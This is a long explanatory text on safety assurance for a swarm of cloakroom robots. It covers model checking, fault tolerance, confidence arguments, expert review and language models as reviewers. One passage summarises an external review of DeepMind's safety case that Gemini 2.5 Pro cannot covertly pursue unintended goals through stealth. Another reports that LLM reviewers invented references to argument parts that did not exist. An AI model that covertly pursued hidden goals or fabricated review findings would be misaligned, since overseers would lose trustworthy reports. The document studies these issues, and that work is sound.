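To calculate the chance that a robot becomes stationary at least once in 200 seconds, the program starts with all the probability on Moving and applies the table 200 times, setting aside any probability that reaches Stationary. The result is about 32%. If five such robots behaved independently, the chance that at least one became stationary would be 1 − 0.68⁵, or about 85%, so a swarm of five would break requirement 2.1 in most trials.

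One robot stopping may make another stop, so the robots are not independent. A model of all five together has 12⁵ = 248,832 combinations of states. Engineers can reduce this to 4,368 with a counting abstraction, which records how many robots are in each state but not which ones. The chance of a robot stopping can then depend on how many have already stopped, but the model no longer distinguishes three robots queuing at a fire exit from three scattered around the room.

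The cloakroom researchers also used a counting abstraction. Their state machine has six states: searching, picking up, dropping off, and a collision-avoidance state for each. They averaged the simulation data over all trials, sorted it into five probability bands, and used it to fill in the PRISM models. They then checked about 55 properties.

Some results were useful for design. In the low-fidelity data, robots were in avoidance states more often than in working ones, so they might keep avoiding each other indefinitely. The researchers plan to add random time limits to prevent this. The verification engineers' feedback also led the designers to add a separate dropping-off state, because simulated robots had been going straight from picking up to searching.

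The averaging is a serious weakness for a safety argument. If all five robots had gathered at the exit in one trial out of 1,000, the average would hardly have changed. PRISM would then have examined every path through a model that barely reflected the most dangerous trial.

### Checking every path of a very small swarm

Engineers can keep the robots' positions in a model if they model each robot separately. In *Towards Temporal Verification of Emergent Behaviours in Swarm Robotic Systems* (2011), Dixon, Winfield and Fisher tried this on an algorithm for keeping a swarm together. Dixon, Winfield and colleagues extended the work in *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems* (2012).

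Under this "alpha" algorithm, a robot drives forward and regularly checks by radio which others are in range. If it hears from fewer than a set number, it turns round. Once it is back in contact, it turns in a random direction so that the swarm does not bunch together. The requirement is that, at every moment, each robot will eventually be in contact again. The researchers wrote this in temporal logic, a notation for statements containing "always" and "eventually".

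The robots moved on grids of between 5 × 5 and 8 × 8 squares whose edges wrapped round. With two robots, the result depended on the assumed timing of their moves. When the robots took turns, or one could move many times before the other, the model checker found runs in which they lost each other permanently. When they moved simultaneously, the requirement held in every two-robot case.

Dixon and colleagues defend modelling the robots' movement as simultaneous, although this seems the less realistic choice because real robots have no shared clock. They argue that real robots travel at nearly the same speed and check for contact several times per step, so two robots that lose each other react at almost the same time. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on how the robots are built and could not have come from model checking. In a cloakroom, one robot with a worn motor could make the assumption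 false.

With three robots, the requirement failed even when they moved simultaneously. The third robot can turn round to rejoin the other two while they drive north side by side, but it follows at the same speed and never catches up. The two in front stay in contact with each other, so neither turns back. Robotics researchers already knew of this flaw, and Dixon and colleagues reproduced it in a separate simulation.

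The algorithm therefore passed with two robots and failed with three. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018), a survey, asks whether a property proved for *n* robots also holds for one more or one fewer, and in this case the property failed when one robot was added.

Checking every swarm size in turn is impractical. On a 5 × 5 grid, a robot with 25 possible positions, four directions and two modes can be in 200 states. Two robots have 40,000 combinations, three have 8 million, and fifty would have about 10¹¹⁵. Even the three-robot model omits sensor noise, differences in speed and lost radio messages.

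### Proofs for a swarm of any size

Kouvaros and Lomuscio, in *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms* (2015), call a property emergent if every swarm with at least a certain number of robots has it. They look for that number, which they call the emergence threshold.

Their method tracks a few representative robots exactly. For the rest, it records only which states are occupied, not how many robots are in each. Adding robots to a swarm can make new behaviour possible, but above a certain size, more robots cannot change whether the property holds. The procedure calculates such a size, and a model checker then tests one swarm of that size. The result, pass or fail, applies to every larger swarm.

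They tried this on the "beta" algorithm, which was designed to fix the flaw in alpha. They checked whether every robot knows that the whole swarm will eventually be permanently connected. On a 5 × 5 grid, they calculated a threshold of 16 robots and concluded that the property fails for a swarm of that size and therefore for every larger one, which no amount of simulation could establish.

The model achieves this generality by leaving out the robots' bodies. A grid of 25 squares can hold 3,000 robots only if they share squares, so the model excludes the main hazard in the cloakroom, which is robots getting in each other's way. The method also ignores probability, so a single bad path counts as a failure however unlikely it is. Lomuscio and Pirovano's *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems* includes probability for swarms of unknown size, but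 its procedure is only partial because no algorithm can settle every question of this kind.

Such a model can also include faults. Kouvaros and Lomuscio's *Verifying Fault-tolerance in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2017) models some robots as having a variable that may stick, flip or drift, and gives a procedure for deciding whether every swarm with at most a given share of faulty robots still has the property. This method gives only a yes or no, whereas the AERoS requirements for a partly faulty swarm limit how much worse its behaviour may become.

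### Do more robots make a swarm safer?

In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Bjerknes and Winfield tested the common assumption that a large swarm is robust because it has robots to spare. They used ten small wheeled robots that travel as a group towards an infrared beacon.

A robot in this swarm can detect whether the beacon is shining on it, but not the beacon's direction. Robots in the light keep slightly further from their neighbours than robots in the shade, which makes the whole group drift towards the beacon. The effect needs at least five robots, so it is a clear case of emergent behaviour.

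Bjerknes and Winfield disabled robots on purpose and measured how long the others took to leave them behind, with ten runs for each condition.

| Failure | Average time to break free |
|---|---|
| None (time to travel the same distance) | 328 s |
| One robot completely dead | 387 s |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 s |
| One robot with only its motors dead | 879 s |
| Two robots with only their motors dead | 1,279 s, and the swarm reached the beacon in only 6 of 10 runs |

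A robot that fails completely is just an obstacle to the others. If only its motors fail, it keeps signalling, so the others treat it as a member of the group and stay close, which holds the group in place.

To predict what happens in larger swarms, Bjerknes and Winfield treat the swarm as a system that works as long as at least *k* of its *N* robots do. If a robot fails on average once every *M* hours, it is still working after *t* hours with probability p = e^(−t/M), and the swarm's reliability is

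R = Σ C(N, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(N−i), summed from i = k to N.

They set *M* to eight hours, a figure from a two-year record of 13 robots, and *k* to 90% of the swarm, because a swarm of ten robots always coped with one motor failure but not always with two. The time *t* is how long the swarm takes to break free of a failed robot. The swarm's width is proportional to √N and its speed to 1/√N, so *t* is proportional to *N*. The experiment with one motor failure gives 87.9 seconds per robot. The figures below are recalculated from this model.

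| Robots | Time to break free | Failures expected in that time | Failures tolerated | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 minutes | 0.3 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 1.2 | 2 | 0.89 |
| 40 | 59 minutes | 4.6 | 4 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 2 hours 27 minutes | 26 | 10 | Below 0.001 |

Doubling the size of the swarm doubles the number of failures it can tolerate but roughly quadruples the number expected, because twice as many robots are at risk for twice as long. Expected failures exceed what the swarm can tolerate once it has a little over 30 robots. If each robot fails every 24 hours on average instead of every eight, a reliability of 0.9 is possible with 70 robots rather than only about 20.

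The exact figures are uncertain. All the experiments used ten robots, so the 90% rule is a guess for larger swarms. The model treats every failure as the worst kind, which makes it pessimistic. It also assumes that a swarm escapes from several failed robots as quickly as from one, although escaping from two took 400 seconds longer in the experiment. Bjerknes and Winfield acknowledge that the true reliability may be somewhat higher or lower. They base their argument on the general trend, and one counterexample is enough to refute the belief that swarms are robust by default.

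Whether the trend applies to the cloakroom depends on the task. Bjerknes and Winfield distinguish team work, which no robot can do alone, from parallel work, in which extra robots only speed things up. Fetching jackets is mostly parallel work, so losing a few robots should only slow it down. *Split over n resource sharing problem* (2026) models area coverage, which one robot can also do alone. It finds that groups as large as 1,000 can outperform a single robot despite failures, if the failure rate rises slowly enough with group size.

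A safety argument, however, is concerned more with blocked passages than with late jackets. In a passage, a robot that stops but keeps signalling could again hold up its neighbours. The AERoS requirements on motor faults cover this kind of failure, but a team that relied on spare robots to meet them would need to test the full-size swarm, since tests with ten robots could miss the effect. Engineers could also deal with failing robots early. In *Anticipating Degradation* (2025), fixing gradual faults before they hindered the swarm worked at least as well as reacting to failures in almost every case tested.

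### What agreement between methods is worth

Two methods that agree are more convincing than one only to the extent that they would fail for different reasons. Suppose, for illustration, that a simulation and a formal model each have a 10% chance of missing a hazard. If their errors are independent, both miss it 1% of the time. If half of each method's misses have a common cause, both miss it about 5% of the time. If the formal model gets all its numbers from the simulation and repeats its errors, both miss it 10% of the time, which is no better than using the simulation alone.

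The cloakroom study is close to the second case. In the PRISM model built from high-fidelity data, a robot was in the red zone in 46 of the 200 steps. The average in the high-fidelity simulation was 46 seconds out of 200, so the formal model appears to have reproduced its input. The researchers present the use of simulation data as a strength because it keeps the models accurate and traceable to one another. Traceability helps find modelling mistakes, but if the simulated wheels grip too well, both results will be wrong by the same amount.

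The physical trials are the more independent check, and they revealed the largest disagreement. But they still share much with the high-fidelity simulation, including the control code, the room, the number of robots and the definition of the red zone. If 85 centimetres is too narrow to keep the exit clear, every method will give the same wrong answer.

A team could make the formal model more independent of the simulation by taking its probabilities from another source. Before running the simulation, for example, engineers could measure how often two real robots meet, build the model from those measurements, and use it to predict how long five robots will spend near the exit. Agreement between the prediction and the simulation would then be informative because the prediction could have been wrong.

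Work on other robots also supports including hardware. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report, describes a robot arm for catching space debris. Its developers combined formal verification with simulation and a physical testbed. Some of the arm's 20 requirements appeared satisfactory in simulation until physical tests exposed the limits of the hardware.

Formal evidence can also go out of date. If a designer changes the distance at which cloakroom robots brake, a proof about the old design no longer covers the swarm. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to automate much of the work of keeping this evidence current. An engineer writes each requirement in restricted English, following a template. Software turns it into a formal statement, sends it to a suitable model checker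 or theorem prover, and attaches the result to the matching claim in the assurance case. When the design changes, the process can run again without an expert in formal methods, though a person still has to rewrite any requirement that has changed.

This would prevent a safety case from citing a proof about an earlier version of the robots, but it would not make the proof more independent of the simulator. Yan and colleagues verify models of control software, which reduce a robot's body to the variables, operations and events that the software can use. None of their four case studies involves a swarm. A cloakroom team could use the method to check that each robot brakes when its sensor reports an obstacle, but would need other evidence about how fifty braking robots affect movement through a passage.

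### Confidence in 28 results at once

So far, each result has had its own confidence level, but the top claim in the safety argument depends on all 28 AERoS requirements holding at once. The calculation below assumes that each requirement caps the rate of some bad event at *p*, and that no bad events occur in the tests. In reality, some of the requirements, such as the weight limit, need no statistics.

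As with the collision limits, an event-free exposure of about 3/p rules out a rate *p* with 95% confidence, because e^(−3) is about 5%. But if each of 28 results has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be high. The union bound limits that chance to the sum of the separate chances, whether or not the results are related. To keep the sum at 5%, each result may have only a 0.05/28 = 0.18% chance of being wrong, so each needs about 99.8% confidence. This raises the event-free exposure to ln(560)/p, or about 6.3/p.

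In the earlier example, supporting an average below one collision a day now takes 6.3 collision-free days instead of three, and showing that the daily chance of a collision is below 1% takes 630 instead of 299. The extra testing is modest because engineers can use the same runs for all 28 requirements.

A team doesn't always have to pay it. Suppose the team accepts the swarm only if it passes all 28 tests in a single round. A swarm that really breaks one of the limits must then pass that particular test by luck, and the chance of this is at most 5% however many other tests there are. The stricter figure matters when engineers keep individual passes. If they fix whatever failed and repeat only the failed tests, every lucky pass stays in the safety case. The pattern makes this easy to do, since each requirement has its own verification argument. (A fix that changes the robots' rules should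 also cancel the earlier passes, because those came from a different swarm.)

### Arguments about confidence

A confidence level of 99.8% accounts only for chance variation in the runs. The grip of the simulated wheels, the averaging in the formal model and the missing camera readings all need an explanation in words. In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011), Hawkins, Kelly, Knight and Graydon proposed putting such explanations in a confidence argument, separate from the safety argument. The safety argument explains why the system's hazards are under control, and the confidence argument explains why a reader should trust the safety argument's evidence and reasoning. The two connect at assurance claim points. Earlier safety cases often mixed both kinds of material in one argument, which made it long and hid the reasoning about hazards.

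The cloakroom's safety argument might use the PRISM results as evidence that robots in a redesigned swarm stay away from the exit. An accompanying confidence argument would cover where the model's probabilities came from, what the averaging removed, which gaps in knowledge remain, and why those gaps are tolerable. Hawkins and his co-authors call such gaps assurance deficits.

A shared error is awkward to record in this scheme, because an assurance claim point belongs to one link in the argument. The simulation results and the PRISM results would each have a confidence argument that could look adequate on its own. Unless someone notices that both results depend on the same wheel model and records this in both arguments, a reader will count the evidence twice.

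Several researchers have proposed calculating a number for confidence in the whole argument. Graydon and Holloway examined such proposals in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017). They found that proponents usually supported a technique with an illustrative example that gave a plausible answer, rather than with an experiment or a historical study. When tried on other cases, the techniques could produce implausible results. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the techniques need further validation before anyone recommends them for deciding whether a critical system is safe to use.

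A combined confidence score can mislead, as an invented cloakroom example shows. Suppose a team scores its confidence that the exit stays clear at 0.9 from the formal model, 0.9 from the simulation and 0.2 from the robot trials. The average is 0.67, which sounds moderately reassuring. Combining only the first two as if they were independent gives 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99. In both calculations, a formal model that repeats the simulator's numbers raises the score without adding information about the exit. The low score from the robot trials should stop the team from opening the cloakroom, because only those trials used real robots.

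## Evidence from expert review

Simulations and robot trials show how a swarm behaves, but someone still has to judge which behaviour is safe enough. In the requirements pattern, expert review supplies this judgement. An expert's opinion that a swarm that met the requirements would operate safely supports the validity claim, G2.3. It does not support the satisfaction claim, because an expert cannot tell from a list of limits whether any robots stay within them.

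### One expert's approval

In their one-sentence description of the cloakroom review, Abeywickrama and colleagues report that an expert in safety-critical systems engineering reviewed the requirements to ensure that they would deliver the swarm's intended safe operation, but they do not give the expert's verdict.

To weigh the review, a reader would need to know how independent the expert was, because someone who had helped choose the 10% limit on stationary robots would be less likely to question it. The reader would also need to know what the expert was asked, because "How could a swarm that met all of these requirements still hurt someone?" tests validity and "Are these requirements clear?" does not. A list of the expert's objections would show how thoroughly the expert had looked for problems, and a list of changes would show how the team responded. If the expert raised no objections,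 the requirements may have been excellent or the expert may have read them quickly.

The published list still has the wrong unit for acceleration and no figure for an acceptable collision force. Perhaps the expert raised both points and the team kept its wording, or the wrong unit appeared after the review. Minutes of the review would show which happened. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) list such minutes as a type of evidence in the safety argument templates that the consultancy Adelard wrote for the UK's defence research laboratory. They want the reviewers to know the system, how people will deploy it, and how to test autonomous systems, which may take more than one person for a swarm.

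### Rules that look safe one at a time

An expert can inspect every rule that a robot follows and still not foresee what fifty robots will do. Suppose each robot at a crossing must give way to any robot on its right. Two or three robots that meet there will pass one after the other. But if four arrive together, one from each side, each has another on its right, and all four wait forever.

An expert might spot this puzzle, since many drivers know it. But few people would guess from reading the rules that a robot following the alpha algorithm could chase the others forever, or that a robot whose motors had failed would delay Bjerknes and Winfield's swarm longer than one that had failed completely.

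The cloakroom expert reviewed requirements instead of robot rules, which avoids part of the difficulty because a limit such as 2.1 already describes the group. But judging whether 10% is low enough still requires predicting how the group will behave. An evacuation specialist could say how wide an exit must be, but not how often the robots would narrow it.

A team could test an expert's foresight by asking the expert, before a simulation is run, to write down where queues will form and which limit the swarm will break first as it grows from ten robots to fifty. An expert who got most of this right would deserve more weight on the next question. The predictions have to be written beforehand because a blockage can look obvious to anyone who has just watched it happen.

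### What two reviewers found in real safety cases

Reviewing a finished argument is a different task, and reviewers can disagree there too. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues describe how two of them separately read three real safety cases and marked any faulty reasoning. The cases were for flying aircraft closer together vertically in European airspace, managing that whole airspace as one system, and storing radioactive waste in a Swiss clay formation. The last column of the table is calculated from the two readers' tallies.

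| Safety case | Marked by reviewer A | Marked by reviewer B | Marked by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical separation | 15 | 18 | 4 |
| Waste storage | 3 (one later withdrawn) | 0 | 0 |
| Whole airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 |

In the vertical separation case, the reviewers agreed even less than they appear to in the table. Fifteen of the 29 faults were repeats of one bad inference. Reviewer B marked every repeat, while reviewer A marked only the first few. If the repeats count as a single fault, the reviewers found 15 different faults between them, and the bad inference was the only one they both found.

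The vertical separation case also contains a mistake that a swarm team could easily make. One of its claims is that there is enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crews' training is valid, but only one of the four supporting statements bears on validity. The other three are statements that the developers have specified various aspects of the training. A cloakroom team would make the same mistake if it supported G2.3 by saying it had written 28 requirements.

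The result for the whole airspace case is more encouraging for swarms. One argument in that case divided the sky into regions, and neither it nor the alternative argument covered what happens between regions, such as when one controller hands an aircraft over to the next. Both reviewers noticed the omission. Greenwell and colleagues call this error "fallacious composition", which means inferring a property of the whole from its parts without considering how the parts interact. It is one of 33 fallacies in their checklist for reviewers. But noticing that an argument omits interactions is much easier than predicting their effects.

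The study was not designed to compare reviewers. The team had chosen cases that outsiders could follow, so neither reviewer needed expertise in aviation or waste storage. The reviewers may have disagreed partly about what counts as a fallacy. No one knows how many faults the three cases contained, so the study cannot show what share the reviewers missed. Measuring that share would require planting known faults in an argument and counting how many the reviewers found.

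Experts can also disagree about the quality of an objection. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) analyses two safety experts' ratings of 171 objections written by a language model. The objections concerned the safety cases for a car's adaptive cruise control and for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The experts gave each objection three scores from 0 to 2, for its description of the flaw, the flaw's location and the reason given for it.

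Rohlinger and his co-authors measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The values ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. The experts' ratings of the reasons given in the cruise control objections matched in 42 of 75 cases (56%), compared with about 57% expected by chance. Chance agreement was high because both experts gave most of the reasons full marks, so the result does not mean that they were guessing. It suggests that a second expert might have judged the cloakroom requirements differently, which a review by one person cannot reveal.

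### Confirmation bias

People tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe, and to read unclear evidence as support. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) treats this confirmation bias as the main weakness of human judgement in evaluating a case. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made the bias a central objection to safety cases in 2011.

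The objection applies to honest and capable engineers as much as to careless ones. Someone filling in the requirements pattern starts from the claim that the swarm satisfies its safety requirements and looks for evidence to support it. The job appears finished once every claim has some support. An engineer could spend a year on this work without ever trying to make the robots block an exit. A reviewer, who usually knows the system less well, then reads the evidence the engineer selected, in the order the engineer chose. Extra evidence may make matters worse, because a longer case can be more persuasive even if the swarm is no safer. Hazard analysis instead starts with an accident and looks for ways the system could cause it.

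One reply is that abandoning safety cases would not remove the argument. Rushby discusses DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, which set 71 objectives for the most critical software. The committee that wrote them must have had reasons to think these objectives were enough, but the guidelines do not state those reasons. When the argument is written down, outsiders can attack it. Defenders of the aviation guidelines can also cite a long safety record, which cloakroom swarms do not have. This reply is a convincing reason to write the argument down, but it does not explain why the developer should write it.

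Other researchers propose translating arguments into formal logic so that a computer can check the reasoning. In *Formal Assurance Arguments*, Graydon surveyed 20 papers that proposed some version of this and found that none gave substantial evidence for any benefit it claimed. He also pointed out that fewer people can read formal logic than prose, so formal arguments might get less scrutiny.

Formal logic would not remove the main doubt either, which is whether engineers have found every hazard. A typical safety argument reasons that engineers looked for hazards adequately and manage every hazard they found, so they manage every hazard. Graydon notes that changing the first premise to "all hazards have been identified" would make this argument logically valid, but the same doubt would then apply to the premise. An automated check would pass a cloakroom safety argument with that premise even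 if nobody had thought of blocked exits.

A more direct way to test a safety case is to have outsiders argue for the opposite conclusion. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports an attempt to do this with Google DeepMind's safety case for its AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind had argued that the model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. This would require both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and an awareness of its own situation, and tests on proxy tasks suggested that Gemini lacked at least one.

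Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the safety case for three months. They came up with their own ways the model might cause harm and developed three counter-cases, which are structured arguments against the developer's conclusion. Some of the problems they found were basic. For example, the safety case did not define "severe harm" or specify whether "internal deployment" meant one team or all of Google.

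The reviewers also concluded that DeepMind had not established that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012, a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither company's staff had to hide anything. This matters for requirements as well, because a team could prove that its system lacks the abilities it considers dangerous and still be wrong about which abilities are dangerous.

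This single review shows that outsiders can find serious gaps in a careful safety case, but not how many gaps they miss. The review took about four person-months and depended on DeepMind having published its argument. The cloakroom team has published much less.

### Building doubts into the argument

The six reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. It aims to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. Its users search systematically for defeaters, which are specific reasons for doubt. In the DeepMind review, two people each went through one branch of the argument, listed its defeaters, and then criticised each other's work.

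Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the claim without showing that it is false. A swarm that meets every requirement and still blocks an exit would rebut the validity claim. If simulations showed no blocked exits but modelled the wheels unrealistically, that would undercut the claim.

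In the templates, an engineer adds each defeater to the diagram next to the claim it threatens, then looks for evidence to answer it. Sometimes the evidence only reduces the doubt, and sometimes the engineer has to weaken the claim or change the system. Bloomfield and colleagues held two workshops with outside experts to collect defeaters. One defeater is that nobody can identify every hazardous event, and Bloomfield and colleagues suggest using simulation to look for accident sequences.

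Their template for requirements has separate branches for whether the requirements are well defined, complete and valid. Under validity, they mention wrong assumptions about how bystanders behave, and emergent problems such as interactions between autonomous systems. The three defeaters below apply this approach to the cloakroom's validity claim. They are invented, except for the limits quoted in them.

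Requirement 4.3 limits how many times robots may come close to a person, but not how long they may stay, so a long encounter counts only once. Nine robots could trap a guest by slowly circling her for fifteen minutes and still meet the limit. This is a rebutting defeater. More test runs that count approaches would not answer it. Engineers would have to measure how long robots stay near each person and whether that person can get away, and they would need advice from a specialist in how people react to robots. They would probably then limit the time robots spend near any one guest. The original claim would have been wrong, and the revised claim would need its own validation.

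**Guests may learn how the robots behave.** Suppose the team set its limits after trials with volunteers who had never met the robots. Once guests know that robots slow down for people, some may step in front of them to jump the queue, or for fun. This is an undercutting defeater, because the limits may still be right but the trials no longer provide much evidence for them. The team could answer it by repeating the trials with volunteers who know the robots well and are allowed to get in their way, then comparing the number of close encounters and blocked passages. Records from a few small events with extra staff would also help, because volunteers in a laboratory may behave better than guests at the end of a concert.

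**The expert may be unable to foresee group effects**, which would weaken the review. The written predictions described above would be evidence on this point, as would a separate review by someone who has run large swarms. If the expert predicted badly, the review could still support simple limits such as the robots' weight, but the limits on stationary robots would have to be based on simulation and trials.

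The third defeater shows that doubts can go on indefinitely, since someone could also doubt the second reviewer. Bloomfield and colleagues recognise this and warn against adding disproportionate complexity. A team has to decide where to stop, and confirmation bias can affect that judgement too.

Authors can also choose doubts that they know they can answer, which *Defeater Cards* (2026) calls "confidence-inflating" defeaters. A cloakroom team might list twenty minor worries about batteries and floor polish, answer all of them, and never mention the exit. *Defeater Cards* recommends recording the reason for including or dismissing each defeater, the assumptions involved and the potential impact. If the team dismisses the worry about playful guests because staff will keep them in order, and a venue later halves its staff, anyone reading the record can see that the worry applies again. But the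 record covers only the doubts that somebody raised, so it works best when people outside the team can add to it.

### Language models as reviewers

A language model can read a long safety case in minutes and raise objections for very little money. Their usefulness depends on how many real faults the model finds and how often it objects to parts that are sound.

In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had four models review four assurance cases for systems that included a medical pump and a driverless car's software. The models, all now old, were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They produced 960 reviews, using three prompt styles and five repeats.

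Some of the objections were useful. DeepSeek-R1, for example, flagged a claim about preventing overdoses from the pump that had no supporting evidence or argument. But all four models sometimes made things up, including references to parts of the argument that did not exist. The models' average ratings of the cases were similar, but their individual ratings agreed about as often as expected by chance, or less often.

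Yu and colleagues could not calculate a hit rate because no public set of assurance cases comes with an agreed list of faults. Instead, one of the researchers rated how informative, coherent and useful each of the models' reviews was. A review could score well on all three and still miss the most dangerous fault in the case. Yu and colleagues conclude that people still need to refine the models' reviews.

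Rohlinger and colleagues also tried to automate the rating of objections. They trained a program on the cases in which their two experts agreed, and report an average F1 score of 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match with the experts' ratings. This could help a team sort through hundreds of objections. But the program could match the experts and still be wrong, because if both had overlooked the same danger, it would have learned to overlook it too. It also rates only the objections that the model raised, so it can't show whether the model missed others.

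Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, measured both hits and false alarms by planting faults. They started with 112 short texts whose arguments human annotators had drawn as diagrams, and made 404 copies, each with one structural fault. Gemini 3.7 Flash then checked every copy and every original three times.

| Planted fault | Copies | Share caught in all three checks |
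|---|---|---|
| A required field is missing | 111 | 93% |
| Two elements have the same identifier | 111 | 100% |
| A link points to an element that does not exist | 112 | 100% |
| Claims support each other in a circle | 70 | 97% |

The model also flagged 11 of the 112 correct diagrams as faulty. At that rate, it would flag about three of the cloakroom's 28 verification arguments if all of them were correct. Its result changed between identical checks for 6% of the correct diagrams. An ordinary program can find the same four kinds of fault without false alarms, in about a thousandth of a second instead of nearly three seconds. Bąba and Chudziak therefore recommend running exact checks first and using language models only for questions that no exact check can settle.

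The test was easier than reviewing a safety case. Each diagram had only three to ten elements, and the arguments were about general topics. Every planted fault was in the form of the argument, so the results do not show whether the model would detect that a limit of 10% leaves an exit unprotected. The model also did not have to propose any defeaters.

One of its mistakes is a particular concern for a review based on defeaters. The model objected to 14% of the diagrams that contained exceptions, which are statements that block an argument, and to 6% of the others. It sometimes treated an exception as support for the argument it blocked. Defeaters play a similar role in a safety case, so a model that made the same mistake with the cloakroom could read "nine robots may trap a guest" as part of the case for safety.

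A team that wanted to use a model on the validity claim could run a harder version of this test. It could take a version of the cloakroom argument that several experts had accepted and add substantive faults to copies of it, such as a limit without a location or a simulation that left out the guests. Human reviewers could review the same copies, which would also provide the missing figure for how many faults people overlook.

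## Studies of argument patterns in use

An argument pattern is worth using if it helps engineers notice problems they would otherwise miss, or saves them work without hiding problems. Much of the published evidence comes from case reports, in which somebody applies a pattern to one system and describes what happened. A case report can show that people managed to use the pattern and found a particular gap, but not that they would have missed the gap otherwise, because nobody did the same job without the pattern. Literature reviews count patterns and publications, surveys and workshops collect opinions, and an accident inquiry explains how one safety case failed. To measure a pattern's benefit, researchers would have to compare engineers who use it with similar engineers who don't.

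### A driverless vehicle and an avionics system

*A Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue*, by Hawkins and Kelly, describes five linked patterns for arguing that software is safe. Engineers apply them at each level of the design, from the overall requirements down to the source code. *Using a Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue*, by Hawkins, Clegg and colleagues, reports trials of the patterns on two systems. At every level, the engineers had to argue that the software met its safety requirements, that those requirements followed from the level above, that the designers had introduced no hazardous errors, and that they had worked out what could go wrong and how to deal with it.

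One system was the Wildcat, a prototype driverless all-terrain vehicle from BAE Systems that follows an off-road route by GPS. If it loses the signal, it estimates its position from motion sensors, and the error can grow without limit, for example in a long tunnel. The researchers considered a single hazard, a collision after the loss of GPS. The relevant requirement was for the vehicle to keep to its last good path until the signal returned.

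To begin the argument, they needed a statement of how the software could contribute to the hazard, but the requirement described only what the vehicle should do. It did not mention a collision or specify whether hardware or software was responsible. They therefore restated the danger as a failure of the software to plan a safe path without GPS. From this they derived two software requirements: to plan from the motion sensors during a brief loss of signal, and to stop the vehicle after 30 seconds.

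The cloakroom's 10% limit on stationary robots has the same weakness as the Wildcat's original requirement. It might be restated as a contribution to a hazard, such as "stationary robots narrow an exit during an evacuation".

The other system was a safety-critical aircraft system at an early stage of development. Its software includes a Controller, which determines what the system should do, and a Safety Monitor, which checks every critical output against a list of safety properties and blocks any that would violate them. The table lists the planned evidence about the Safety Monitor at each level of design.

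| Level of design | Evidence | What the evidence is compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Whole software | System tests | The safety properties |
| Module | Module tests | The module's specification |
| Classes (the parts of a module) | Unit tests | The class design |
| Source code | Automated analysis | Notes in the code that state what it must do |

Only the system tests compare the software directly with the safety properties. If the designers had left a property out of the class design, the code could pass every unit test and still be unsafe. Filling in the patterns exposed this gap, and the developers then needed to show that each level of the design had preserved the properties. The trial also showed that the developers had looked for new kinds of failure only at the software architecture level, and not very systematically.

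Both gaps concern goals that Hawkins and Kelly make optional at each level. An engineer who leaves one out may have to justify the decision, but could also replace the goal about preserving requirements with a bare assumption, which Hawkins and Kelly warn would greatly weaken the argument. A less careful engineer using the same patterns might therefore have found neither gap. The catalogue also lists the Wildcat's problem, a poorly identified software contribution, among its pitfalls, so an engineer with a short checklist of these pitfalls might have found it too.

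Hawkins and Kelly wrote the patterns and co-wrote the report on the trials. The people who built the Wildcat argument had never used the patterns and had little experience of safety cases. They were confused at first but found the patterns relatively easy to apply, which is better evidence of usability than a trial by experts would be. However, they stopped before the stage of presenting evidence, so they never had to judge whether any evidence was good enough.

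The avionics developers learned from the argument that much of their effort went into general assurance activities instead of the specific ways their software could contribute to a hazard. Hawkins and colleagues think the developers might otherwise have discovered the gaps later, at greater cost. This is plausible but untested, because no second team worked on the same system without the patterns.

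### Applications of AMLAS

The most complete public example of AMLAS in use is SMIRK, an emergency braking system for pedestrians that a Swedish group of companies and researchers built as a demonstrator. It runs only in a simulator. A radar detects an object in the car's path, and a neural network determines from the camera image whether it is a person. The group chose easy conditions: a rural road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 kilometres per hour, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The group still had to produce 34 kinds of artefact, and the safety case was large.

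One requirement allowed the network at most one false detection per 1,000 images within 80 metres. In testing, the network made about two per 1,000 on the verification data, which the group had kept out of training. Adding a second network, built to reject objects unlike those in the training data, reduced the rate to 0.15 per 1,000. But the second network could not reliably distinguish a cylinder from a person at close range, so the group used it only for objects at least ten metres away. In the log of erroneous behaviour that AMLAS requires, the group recorded this weakness and the poorer detection of partly hidden pedestrians and distant children.

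In 25 simulated encounters with a pedestrian, SMIRK braked at the first opportunity every time and avoided 23 collisions. In the other two, the pedestrian started no more than 20 metres from the car. These results support a claim about the simulated road, and the group limited its conclusion to the conditions it had specified.

AMLAS contributed by requiring independent test data and a record of the known weaknesses. It should not be credited with finding the false detections, since any competent test would have found them. AMLAS also required the group to validate its requirements, and a formal inspection by project members added two more, that the system recognise pedestrians of any size and that it recognise them whatever their appearance.

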